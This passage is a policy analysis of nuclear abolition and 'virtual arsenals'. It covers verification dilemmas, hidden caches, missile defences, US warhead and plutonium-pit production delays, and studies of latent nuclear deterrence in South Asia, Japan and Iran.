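Even a deep tunnel is safer if its location is secret, because an attacker needs accurate coordinates to destroy a buried target and may also need to know where the entrances are. Inspectors need much the same information to check that nobody has started to rebuild. Mazarr called this "a powerful dilemma between verification and survivability" and was not sure that anyone could resolve it. Schelling noted that once inspectors visit a warhead store, its location is no longer secret.

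A country could keep its tunnels closed to inspectors, but its rivals would probably assume the worst. In the late 1970s Moscow began a huge underground complex at Yamantau Mountain, and work there seemed to resume in the 1990s, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the site now appears to be abandoned. General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, said of the Russians, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there." Both countries had thousands of warheads at the time, so the United States could tolerate not knowing. In a world without nuclear weapons, a tunnel like that might be enough to start a race to rebuild them.

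A country may be able to protect small objects and still let inspectors count them. Suppose a treaty allows a country ten sets of warhead parts, and the country builds a hundred identical shelters. Inspectors open a random selection to check that about one in ten is occupied, and when they leave, the country moves the sets. The inspectors can estimate the total without knowing where any set will be the following week. An enemy that fired ten weapons at ten shelters would destroy one set on average. American planners considered decoys for similar reasons when looking for a safe way to base the MX missile.

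This could help Mazarr's version of a virtual arsenal, in which countries keep their warheads in pieces. Schell's version needs factories, and a country cannot move a plutonium plant among a hundred shelters. The method also makes it easier to hide an extra set of weapon parts. If a country may legally move parts in secret, inspectors who discover a movement cannot tell whether the parts are from the ten permitted sets or from an eleventh.

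### Hidden weapons

Inspectors have a better chance of finding a secret factory than a few bombs that a country never gave up. Schelling reckoned the plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer compartment, or could sit at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide it from radiation detectors. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower made the success of such a scheme at all doubtful. He also expected a "responsible" government to make sure it had some material for a crisis, and to assume that others had done the same.

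Old production records would not reliably show whether a government had hidden material. Factories lose some in pipes, waste and demolished buildings, and any amount they cannot explain from their records is called material unaccounted for. Ford thinks the nuclear powers probably cannot reliably account for thousands of weapons' worth. Most of it is presumably lost, but a government could use the same uncertainty to hide material it still had. For example, a country that had made 100 tonnes of plutonium and could account for 99 per cent would still be missing a tonne, enough for more than 150 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which used about six kilograms.

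According to the Stimson Center (1997), a Washington research institute, critics of disarmament often consider it decisive that nobody could ever satisfactorily rule out a secret cache. Another Stimson Center paper was more encouraging about factories, reporting that inspectors in Iraq were confident they had found all the significant nuclear weapons facilities despite Iraq's efforts to conceal them. But Iraq let those inspectors in only after losing a war, and the paper accepted that no system could give absolute assurance that a former nuclear power had not hidden a small number of weapons.

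Drell, in *Roots and risks of total nuclear disarmament*, accepts that abolition would require far more intrusive monitoring than any country has yet allowed, but is optimistic that inspectors could detect an effort to rebuild. That may well be right, because rebuilding involves people, deliveries and construction, but keeping a bomb hidden since before the treaty involves almost no activity. The National Academies treat the search for hidden stocks and the search for secret production as separate problems, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

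Inspection has to be more reliable when other countries have fewer weapons, because each hidden weapon then matters more. American officials have often judged verification by the Nitze-Baker standard, under which inspectors must be able to catch a violation before it becomes militarily significant. Ten hidden weapons would add 1 per cent to an arsenal of 1,000 and 10 per cent to one of 100. Ford argues that if everyone else has none, even the first hidden weapon is significant. For the same reason, Kahn concluded that complete disarmament depends almost absolutely on "a zero rate of violation".

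A violator with hidden weapons also doesn't have to wait to rebuild. In the earlier case of two slow rebuilders, A needed three months to finish its first weapon and then had a monopoly for one month. If A has hidden ten weapons, it can bring them out on the first day. Even if B starts to rebuild that same day, A's monopoly lasts for the three months B needs.

Supporters of virtual arsenals can reply that the violator's rivals would still rearm, but they could do so only if their capacity to rebuild survived an attack with the hidden weapons. Blair therefore wanted virtual arsenals to withstand a first strike even if it came without warning and after inspection had failed badly. Ten hidden bombs could hit every link in a six-link chain, but would destroy only a tenth of the sets of parts in the hundred shelters. Good protection can make up for some failures of inspection, though better inspection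 may weaken that protection.

Kahn thought it reasonable to presume that governments would hide some weapons or parts in case the other side did. But if A and B each have ten secret bombs, neither knows that the other could retaliate, so neither has much reason to be deterred. To deter each other, they would have to drop hints. Schelling wondered whether former nuclear powers would look for ways to make their potential known, and gave Israel's "publicized secret" as an example. Israel has not joined the treaty that forbids most countries from having nuclear weapons, whereas a government that hinted at a hidden arsenal after abolition would be confessing to a violation and giving its rivals a reason to rebuild.

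### The biological weapons ban

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, even though many countries could make them with equipment and knowledge that also have peaceful uses. Acton and two colleagues, and separately Drell and Jeanloz, have taken this as a hopeful sign that countries could ban nuclear weapons even if many could still build them.

Ford describes the convention as essentially a statement of a norm, with no system for checking or enforcing compliance. Some governments refuse to join, and others have joined and quietly kept their programmes. He doubts that either disarmament campaigners or the present nuclear powers would accept nuclear abolition on such terms.

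The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban can last for decades, and that most governments may respect it, even though almost any advanced country could break it. It also shows that a large violation can go unpunished for years. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Its rivals came to no great harm, partly because biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and partly because the United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons and then discovered a rival's hidden ones would have no comparable means of retaliating.

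Philip Zelikow, an American historian and former official, worried that a country might threaten to use biological weapons to deter a rival from rebuilding its nuclear arsenal. A biological weapons treaty that nobody can verify would then weaken the ban on nuclear weapons.

### Missile defences

A country might hope to shoot down the few weapons that inspection might miss, as Schell and Payne proposed. Payne also had shelters in mind. Ford, setting out the US government's view in 2007, argued that defences would make cheating less attractive and, even if they eventually failed, would give other countries time to respond. He thought those countries might need the time because governments had reacted so slowly to the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

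A chain is hard to defend because losing any one link breaks it. Suppose a violator fires one missile at each of the six links, every missile that gets through destroys its target, and the defence stops 80 per cent of them. All six links would survive only 26 per cent of the time. To give the chain a 90 per cent chance of surviving intact, the defence would have to stop more than 98 per cent. Defences are therefore more useful to a country that has also built spare links.

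The violator could also have defences, so Michael Brown, whom Ford cites among the doubters, thought that a treaty might have to ban them. Suppose that, in the example of the two slow rebuilders, a missile defence can stop about ten weapons, which either side can build in a month. A side whose rival has defences then needs about an extra month's production before it can threaten an attack.

| Who has defences | A can threaten B from | B can threaten A from | A's advantage |
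|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Both | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 month |
| Only B | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Only A | Month 3 | Month 5 | 2 months |

If both sides have defences, B gains a month of warning, as the US government argued in 2007, but A's advantage lasts just as long. If only B has them, A's advantage disappears, and if only A has them, it doubles. Payne conceded that the prospect of unequal defences could make it much harder to reach an abolition agreement.

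Harald Müller suggested limiting each country's defences so that they could stop far fewer missiles than the rest of the world could muster against it. A defence that can stop ten weapons would not protect a violator from five countries that had each rebuilt ten. The limit is sensible, but it relies on the violator believing that all five would rearm and act together. Some might stay out, particularly if the violator was a great power that had a quarrel with only one of them.

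Ford adds that if a country expects a violator to have defences, it has to plan to rebuild enough weapons to overwhelm them. It will then need larger plants and more storage, which cost more and are harder to hide from an attacker.

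## How fast can nuclear weapons be rebuilt, and does the ability last?

The proposals for virtual arsenals assumed that governments could rebuild their weapons in a few days to a year or more. Nobody has tested this, but the United States has spent more than thirty years first cutting back its ability to make warheads and then trying to recover it. Its record is the best public evidence of how fast a country could rebuild an arsenal from factories alone.

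### From spare warheads to new factories

The 1994 policy review that kept spare warheads in reserve called its approach "lead and hedge". The United States would lead in reducing its forces and hedge by keeping enough room on its missiles and bombers to carry the spares. Ford recounts that the George W. Bush administration planned to replace much of this reserve with laboratories and factories, which it called a "responsive" infrastructure. The Obama administration planned to give up spare warheads as the factories came into use.

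The reserve resembles Mazarr's virtual arsenal, in which the warheads still exist. The responsive infrastructure is closer to Schell's, in which only the factories and materials remain. The United States has therefore been attempting to move, on a small scale, from the first to the second while thousands of live weapons protect it.

It still lacks those factories in 2026, and it now wants them largely for a different purpose. Brandon Williams runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains American warheads. In April, he told Congress that the agency had to rebuild its production capacity "on a timeline that influences adversaries' decisions" (Williams, 2026). Gold and Wagner had hoped for much the same effect in 1990, but as a way to allow smaller standing forces. NNSA is running seven warhead programmes at once, according to the Congressional Research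 Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that an internal memo from February also calls for at least two new "Rapid Capability" weapons by the end of 2028.

### The plutonium bottleneck

The plutonium pit has been the hardest part to replace. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made American pits until 1989, when it closed because of its environmental record, partway through a production run for the W88 submarine warhead. Officials saw no great need for more pits, but later realised they would have to remove some W88 pits from the stockpile to check their condition, and would need replacements.

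Los Alamos set up a smaller production line and finished its first pit in 2003. Rocky Flats had shaped its pits from wrought metal, but Los Alamos cast them because it had less space and needed fewer pits. Cast metal is slightly weaker, and the W88 design left little margin for error. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratory could not check the cast pits by exploding one. The new pit did not pass NNSA's quality review until 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed. One of the experts Ford interviewed said that relearning the work after ten years had been really hard, and wondered what it would be like after twenty or fifty.

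The recovery did not last. In 2011, workers at Los Alamos mishandled plutonium rods for a photo shoot, and the plutonium facility shut down for several years. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, reported that NNSA produced the first certified pit for the newer W87-1 warhead in October 2024, but did not say how many followed. The Los Alamos Study Group, a local campaign group, says NNSA missed the first legal target, of 10 pits. In April 2026 the energy secretary told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. The table compares these reports with the minimums in the U.S. Code's *Plutonium pit production capacity*.

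| Year | Certified pits required by law | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | First W87-1 pit in October; target missed |
| 2025 | 20 | No public total |
| 2026 | 30 | Production had "just begun" in April |
| 2030 | 80 | NNSA aims for 80 a year "as close to 2030 as possible" |

Production goals have risen anyway. *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes a plan to reach 30 pits a year at Los Alamos by December 2028. The February memo calls for 60 a year by the same date, with the ability to increase to 100. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require a capacity of 180 a year, while the Senate's version set no number.

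A second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is supposed to make 50 of the 80 pits a year. In October, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported an official price of $23.5 billion for its main building. Liang gives the plant's expected completion date as September 2035. Los Alamos would therefore have to make all 80 pits in 2030 by itself, nearly three times the 30 a year for which it is still installing equipment.

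The delay had fairly ordinary causes and occurred without any bombing or sabotage. Los Alamos had trouble obtaining gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Officials told GAO that the Savannah River project struggled to hire qualified design engineers. The Department of Energy (2026) judged that the contractor had "underperformed", with planned construction packages slipping well past their dates.

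Uranium parts could also delay a country that can already make enough plutonium pits. NNSA is replacing an 80-year-old building that processes enriched uranium, and GAO (2025) found that the new plant would not be fully operational until 2034, eight years late.

Production can finish early when a line is already running. NNSA completed the uranium subassemblies for the B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, seven months ahead of schedule (NNSA, 2026). This suggests that much of the delay comes from starting or restarting production, which a disarmed country would have to do.

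### Russia's running start

Russia regularly remakes its warheads, which probably gives it a large lead in making pits. James Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin inferred this in a 2010 paper that Ford cites, and called the difference potentially "strategically problematic" in a race to rebuild.

The inference is based on Russian practice, not published production figures, but simple arithmetic supports it. A country that has 4,000 warheads and remakes each one, including the pit, every fifteen years must finish about 270 a year, so its workers never go long without making one.

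Russia would start a reconstitution race with that advantage if abolition came tomorrow, but would not automatically keep it. Once a treaty stopped the remanufacturing, Russian workers would begin to lose their practice too.

### The loss of Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a Trident submarine missile warhead that entered service in 1978. Its composition is secret. Press accounts have suggested that it is an aerogel, a very light solid, and that it fills some of the space between the two explosive stages of a hydrogen bomb.

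In 2000, officials began planning to refurbish the W76, with work due to start in 2007. They discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more and that there was apparently no adequate modern substitute. NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left.

Engineers had to develop a new process for making Fogbank almost from scratch, and it had to meet modern environmental and safety rules. The new material was not quite equivalent to the old. By 2007, when the refurbishment was supposed to begin, the problem had become a crisis. The engineers produced a satisfactory version in 2008, but at first they did not know what they had done to fix it.

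Further study found that the original process had accidentally introduced an impurity that slightly changed Fogbank's structure and improved it. The modern process made Fogbank too pure to work properly, so manufacturers now add a little of the impurity on purpose.

Better records would have helped, but probably not enough, because the original workers did not know the impurity mattered and so could not have recorded its importance. A disarmed country might likewise preserve every blueprint and still discover during a crisis that one of its materials no longer works.

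A large enough stock of parts and materials can cover a long gap in production, though it also gives inspectors more to watch. For two decades, the United States relied on old supplies of "binary" alloy, which goes into the cases around a warhead's essential components. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced in November that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee could make the alloy again.

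### Skills, money and practice

Weapons designers told Ford that people learn to design weapons by doing it alongside someone who already knows how. In the late 1990s, about 60 per cent of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. They would now be in their mid-seventies or older, and few people who designed a warhead and then saw it tested can still be at work. A disarmed country would have to recruit successors who would not make nuclear weapons during their careers.

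Ford's witnesses worked for laboratories that have an interest in warning about lost skills. But missed production targets also suggest that skills have been lost, as do audits by GAO, which does not depend on the laboratories' budgets.

Keeping the skills would be expensive even if the industry produced nothing. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush made cuts that halved the rate of American warhead production. A 1992 study found that this had little effect on the size or cost of the weapons complex, because most of the costs were fixed. A government with no warheads might therefore have to pay for much of a weapons industry every year and justify the expense to other departments.

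RAND analyst Peter Wilson expected abolition to make the subject "out of sight, out of mind". Signs of such neglect appeared even while the United States had thousands of warheads. The Nevada test site was supposed to be ready to resume explosions within two years of an order, but reportedly met that standard mostly on paper. In 2007 an Air Force bomber carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without its crew knowing. Investigators traced the mistake to a declining focus on nuclear work since the end of the Cold War.

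Some disarmament campaigners welcome this kind of decay because they hope the nuclear powers will eventually forget how to rebuild, and so disarm by accident. Ford replies that countries would forget at different speeds. In the earlier case of two slow rebuilders, each side needed three months and A had a monopoly for one month. If B's lead time has grown to fifteen months without anyone noticing, A's monopoly lasts thirteen months.

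Mazarr thought such long-term differences were "a rather easy problem to solve", because a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let either side destroy the other's force. His argument is reasonable once both sides have rebuilt substantial arsenals, but it does not help B during the thirteen months when it has no weapons. B also may not discover the problem until it tries to build a weapon, as happened to the United States with Fogbank.

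One remedy would be a treaty that lets each country make a few pits a year in front of inspectors and then melt them down. Workers would stay in practice, and governments could measure their lead times more accurately. This would also help the inspectors, who would need people able to recognise a weapons programme. The Acheson-Lilienthal board wanted its international authority to research atomic explosives for this reason.

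But a practice pit can be used in a bomb until someone melts it down, and a routine production run could be the start of actual rearmament. Ford fears a vicious circle in which doubts about inspection lead governments to make more elaborate preparations, which are themselves hard to inspect.

### Would 3D printing help?

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object in layers from a digital file, whereas conventional machine tools cut it from a larger block. American weapons laboratories are adopting the technique. The file and the machine can replace some of an experienced machinist's knowledge, and a printer can switch between parts without retooling. This could save time on the prototypes and small batches a country would need early in a race to rebuild.

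3D printing could also hide weapons work. A visitor can tell what a conventional workshop makes from its moulds and special tools, but a printer reveals much less. A government could send a design file electronically instead of shipping a suspicious part across a border. NNSA warned in 2017 that improvements in 3D printing might open new routes to nuclear weapons.

Hiding the work would do more damage than speeding it up. In the earlier example of two slow rebuilders, if printing cuts both lead times from three months to two, B's warning falls from two months to one, but A's monopoly still lasts one month. If printing also hides A's work for an extra month, B gets no warning and A's monopoly doubles to two months.

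The effect would probably be smaller. A printer cannot produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which a country starting without them would have to obtain first. A printed pit would also be a new product that needed certification, and Los Alamos took four years to certify its first cast pit. The digital file for a Fogbank part would not have included the impurity. Printing would probably help most with casings and other non-nuclear components.

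Automated machine tools, an earlier advance similar to 3D printing, had little visible effect on relations between countries with nuclear programmes. 3D printing might even make inspection easier in some cases, because a civil factory could show inspectors digital records of what it had made. If the owner opened all the files, the records would reassure inspectors about that factory, but they would not reveal a second printer kept somewhere else.

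### Days, weeks or months

The next table shows how long a pit plant would take to supply 36 weapons (consistent with Mazarr's "few dozen") or 1,000 (within the range RAND's analysts discussed). The times are for a plant already running at full speed.

| Pits a year | Where the rate comes from | Time for 36 | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Plan for Los Alamos by the end of 2028 | 14 months | 33 years |
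| 80 | Legal requirement for 2030 | 5 months | 12.5 years |
| 180 | House bill, July 2026 | 2.5 months | 5.5 years |
| 2,000 | Rate needed to make 1,000 in six months | 1 week | 6 months |

Rebuilding 1,000 weapons in six months would take a plant with eleven times the capacity in the House bill. The United States once had industry on roughly that scale. In 1965, its factory for neutron generators, which help start the nuclear reaction in a warhead, made 12,000 of them. The factory that replaced it was designed to make at most about 1,500 a year. RAND's version of a virtual arsenal would therefore require either reviving Cold War industry or keeping a large store of finished pits.

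Storing pits looks technically feasible. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that NNSA is hurrying to solve a problem that does not exist. It recounts that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least a century. The pits now in the stockpile are 37 to 48 years old, and a 2025 JASON study again found that their plutonium was ageing slowly. A proposed amendment in Congress would require an assessment of whether existing pits could be reused (ExchangeMonitor, June 2026).

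Mazarr's estimate of "days or weeks" therefore remains plausible for decades, as long as governments keep the warheads and their crews practise assembling them. Schell's estimate of a few weeks is plausible only if countries keep finished pits or their factories never fully stop. A country that kept its plutonium as plain metal and let its pit factory close would probably need years to make a modern warhead.

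It might make a cruder one much sooner. American officials have been working to exacting standards under peacetime safety rules, and a frightened government would relax both. One expert, comparing weapons to aircraft, asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22, an advanced fighter jet, or "just a biplane". The Manhattan Project began in 1942 with no plutonium or experience and built the first American bombs in about three years. A country that already had the material and a simple, tested design should be able to do it far faster.

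The bombs of the 1940s were too large and inefficient for modern missiles. A simple design may be of little use against a factory deep underground, but it would be enough to threaten a city. Schelling wanted forces suited to retaliation to be easier to rebuild than forces suited to attack. The engineering may favour this, but only for countries that have already buried their factories.

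## Has the ability to build nuclear weapons deterred attack or invited it?

No country has raced to rebuild an abolished arsenal, so the nearest evidence comes from countries that could have built nuclear weapons but had not. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counts 33 countries that have had the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Only ten countries have built a bomb. This ability should have made rivals more careful if Schell was right, or given them a reason to attack before the bomb was ready if his critics were right.

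### Why a rival's progress can provoke an attack

A government considering a preventive attack has to compare what it would lose by fighting now with what it expects to lose if its rival gets the bomb. A simple way to estimate the second loss is to multiply the chance that the rival will succeed by the yearly loss after that and by the number of years of loss the attack would prevent. The figures below are invented.

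| | Attack ends the programme | Attack only delays it | Rival may well fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bomb if left alone | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Loss in each year after that | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Years of loss prevented | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected loss prevented | 80 | 16 | 30 |
| Cost of attacking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Is an attack tempting? | Yes | No | No |

The usual difficulty for attackers is that bombs do not destroy knowledge. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of his book, suggests that a country with the necessary expertise can rebuild its nuclear sites in a few years.

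War harms both sides, so they should prefer a deal. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, use a bargaining model to explain why they may not reach one. A government cannot bind itself not to exploit a weapon it later acquires. It could offer its rival concessions in advance, such as territory, but for a weapon as powerful as the bomb, the concessions might have to be large enough to threaten its own survival.

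The speed of a shift in the balance of power affects the risk of war. When the shift is spread over forty years, the two sides can adjust through small concessions, none of them worth a war. But if the whole shift comes on the day one side finishes its first nuclear weapon, the other may never have a better time to fight than before that day.

In Bas and Coe's model, the new weapon arrives at a random time, so governments have to act on what they expect. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. In June 1946 President Truman wrote "drop one on Stalin" in a note to himself, yet he let the Soviet programme continue. Bas and Coe think this was partly because Americans didn't expect a Soviet bomb for a long time.

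In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) add a rival that can only partly observe the nuclear programme. Without a deal, the rival waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. Sometimes it waits too long, and sometimes it attacks a programme that was not close to success. The invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, is an example of the second mistake.

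A rival can wait for years while a slow programme develops, but a fast one may force it to decide within weeks, on poor evidence, whether to attack. A state is probably in most danger when it is close enough to a bomb to alarm a rival but too far away to finish one before the rival attacks.

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Their count doesn't measure how often this temptation leads to war.

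### Threatening with a bomb that does not exist

In March 1977 a senior Yugoslav commander, General Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Fuhrmann distinguishes three threats that a country in this position can make. It can threaten to acquire the bomb, which most rivals would dislike even if nobody used it. It can threaten to build one and use it later in the war, as in Schell's scheme. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one.

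A threat to acquire the bomb is easier to believe than a threat to use it, since acquiring it kills nobody. But the threat deters only if the rival thinks the country will stay unarmed when left alone, because a rival that expects a bomb in any case gains nothing by holding back.

A war may end before a threat of later use can be carried out, which is the weakness Waltz saw in virtual arsenals. Iraq tried to carry out something like this threat after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when Saddam Hussein started a crash programme to produce a crude bomb by April 1991. The American-led coalition began its ground offensive on 24 February and had liberated Kuwait four days later. Iraq's programme worried the American commanders but did not stop them from attacking.

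Fuhrmann concludes that latency can deter under three conditions:

- The country has a known enrichment or reprocessing plant, which shortens the wait and shows that it is serious.
- The stakes are high enough to make a decision to build the bomb believable.
- Its rivals do not think that it is already racing to build one.

The last condition is essential only when a country threatens to acquire the bomb, but Fuhrmann thinks restraint makes a preventive attack less likely in every case.

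### What the studies found

Fuhrmann and his collaborators, some of them nuclear engineers, identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites, from laboratories to commercial plants. In the test he describes most fully, Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies matched. He compared the change in this measure after one country acquired the technology with the change in similar pairs where neither country had acquired it.

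The rivals' policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike for at least six years when the country was not racing for a bomb, and 10 to 32 per cent less alike when it was. In his other tests, latent countries that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those that raced deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

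Voting at the United Nations is very different from deciding to go to war. Fuhrmann also regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies, because he could code what a country was doing but not what its rivals believed. Israeli officials, for example, have disagreed among themselves about Iran's intentions.

In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark had compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and reached a much bleaker conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". An earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach had found that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes, but Mehta and Whitlark used a different design and found no significant link.

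Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. Suppose latency reduces disputes by 10 per cent for five restrained countries and increases them by 10 per cent for five that are racing. If all ten had the same number of disputes before, a study of the whole group would find no effect, even though latency affected all ten. So Fuhrmann's division of countries by political aims could be compatible with a null result, but it would not explain away the coercion that Mehta and Whitlark found.

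Any such study also has to account for the reasons countries acquire these plants, because they do not do so at random. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, looked at 32 countries that had been latent at some time. Ten had built nuclear weapons, another 17 had run weapons programmes, and only five had never had one. Alliances, long-standing rivalries and economic capacity were better than energy needs at explaining which countries acquired the technology. A country with a dangerous neighbour is more likely both to build an enrichment plant and to be in a military dispute, so a simple comparison would make the plant look more dangerous than it is.

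In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe examines what a country can extract from a stronger one by threatening to build the bomb. He compares how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran dealt with the United States. He argues that a country needs enough technology to make the threat believable, but not so much that nobody trusts its promise to stop. He thinks a country is best placed around the point where it can produce fissile material.

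Fuhrmann is more optimistic about countries beyond that point. He thinks they can still reassure others by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Japan's experience supports his view, since it has separated plutonium for decades, yet few foreign governments expect it to build a bomb. Iran's recent history looks more like what Volpe warned about, since each technical advance made its assurances harder to accept.

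The studies agree more about what latency does within alliances. Whitlark and Mehta think the benefits for deterrence "may be overstated", but agree that a latent ally can bargain harder with its protector, as West Germany did during the Cold War.

### India and Pakistan before 1998

Pakistan could probably produce the material for a bomb by the late 1980s, more than a decade after India's first test. Neither government openly claimed a nuclear arsenal until both tested weapons in May 1998. Woolsey estimated that each was days from having one. For some years, then, the two had something close to Mazarr's virtual arsenals, though without a treaty or inspectors.

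In early 1990 a Pakistani-supported uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir raised fears of a fourth war between India and Pakistan. Devin Hagerty, an American political scientist, argued in a 1995 study of the crisis that the possibility of nuclear war was largely what held each government back, because each knew the other could produce nuclear weapons. He doubted later reports that Pakistan had prepared weapons for use.

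Other explanations are possible. The United States sent Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, to both capitals that May to calm the dispute. American military attachés who visited the border areas saw little sign that either army was about to attack, so there may have been no planned attack to deter. Latency also did not stop Pakistan from supporting the insurgents, and it may have made that support feel safer.

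Openly declared weapons were not clearly better at preventing conflict. In 1999, a year after the tests, Pakistan sent troops across the Line of Control at Kargil, starting a limited war. One crisis and one small war are too few cases to rank the two kinds of arsenal, but they give no sign that assembling the weapons made South Asia more peaceful.

India and Pakistan first had to get through a dangerous period while they were developing nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Indian officials reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. Such an agreement protects the means of rebuilding more cheaply than tunnels do. But it also gives each side a list of targets, and a government that expected to lose a war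 might break the agreement.

### Japan and its protector

American intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude bomb within a year, though other estimates range from less than six months to about two years. Fuhrmann quotes a former Japanese defence minister who called this capacity "a tacit nuclear deterrent". He also quotes an unnamed defence official who thought Japan would start building weapons if a North Korean missile, even one without a nuclear warhead, hit its soil.

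The clearest benefit of being able to build nuclear weapons has been reassurance from the United States. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Shoichi Nakagawa, the policy chief of Japan's governing party, called for a debate on nuclear weapons. Condoleezza Rice hurried to reassure Tokyo soon afterward.

Rice would probably have gone to Tokyo after North Korea's test even if Japan had had no plutonium, since she also went on to Seoul to reassure South Korea, which had no working reprocessing or enrichment plant. Japan's latency may have added urgency. Fuhrmann's statistics suggest that this happens more widely, since American allies that acquire the technology eventually receive more American troops. But a growing threat could explain both the technology and the troops.

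The United States can also respond to an ally's nuclear programme with pressure instead of reassurance. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador in Seoul advised making clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. Japan was better placed because it already had an open civilian programme, and Whitlark and Mehta find that the United States is more likely to cooperate with latent states with open programmes.

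Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands particularly well placed to use latent deterrence. All three are also American allies. Nobody has attacked Japan since 1945, but the American arsenal is enough to explain that, so Japan has never had to rely solely on its ability to build nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Iran

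Iran's leaders expected their nuclear technology to protect them. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once said that after Iran mastered the production of nuclear fuel, attacking it would be "foolhardy". Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and again starting on 28 February 2026.

The 2015 nuclear agreement left Iran able to build nuclear weapons but was meant to make doing so slower. Iran could go on enriching uranium, but with fewer centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, and a much smaller stock of enriched uranium. This lengthened its breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is shorter than the lead time because it doesn't include turning the uranium into a weapon. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

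When Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency still used this figure in September 2026 because it could not establish how much of the uranium remained or where it was. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the material could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

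The stock of 60 per cent uranium matters more than the large plants because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, and Iran has one chain of 174 centrifuges, each doing five standard units of enrichment work a year. By the standard formula, starting from natural uranium would take about 4,800 units of work, or five and a half years. Starting from 60 per cent would take about 56 units, or less than a month. A workshop with fewer than 200 machines could therefore matter a great deal, but only if the stock has survived.

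#### What survived

The attacks in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports for Reuters. Officials disagreed about how much time this had gained:

- An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, suggested a delay of months.
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could have a few chains of centrifuges running within months.
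- The Pentagon estimated one to two years, and probably closer to two.
- John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild.

These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. Replacing an industrial plant could take years, while installing a few hundred centrifuges in a tunnel might take months. Grossi's estimate is more relevant to a first bomb, provided Iran still has the enriched uranium and can reach it.

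The estimates also date from 2025, before the second war. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) confirms that attacks since February have hit nuclear facilities again, which may have lengthened the delay. But inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025, and in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026 they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

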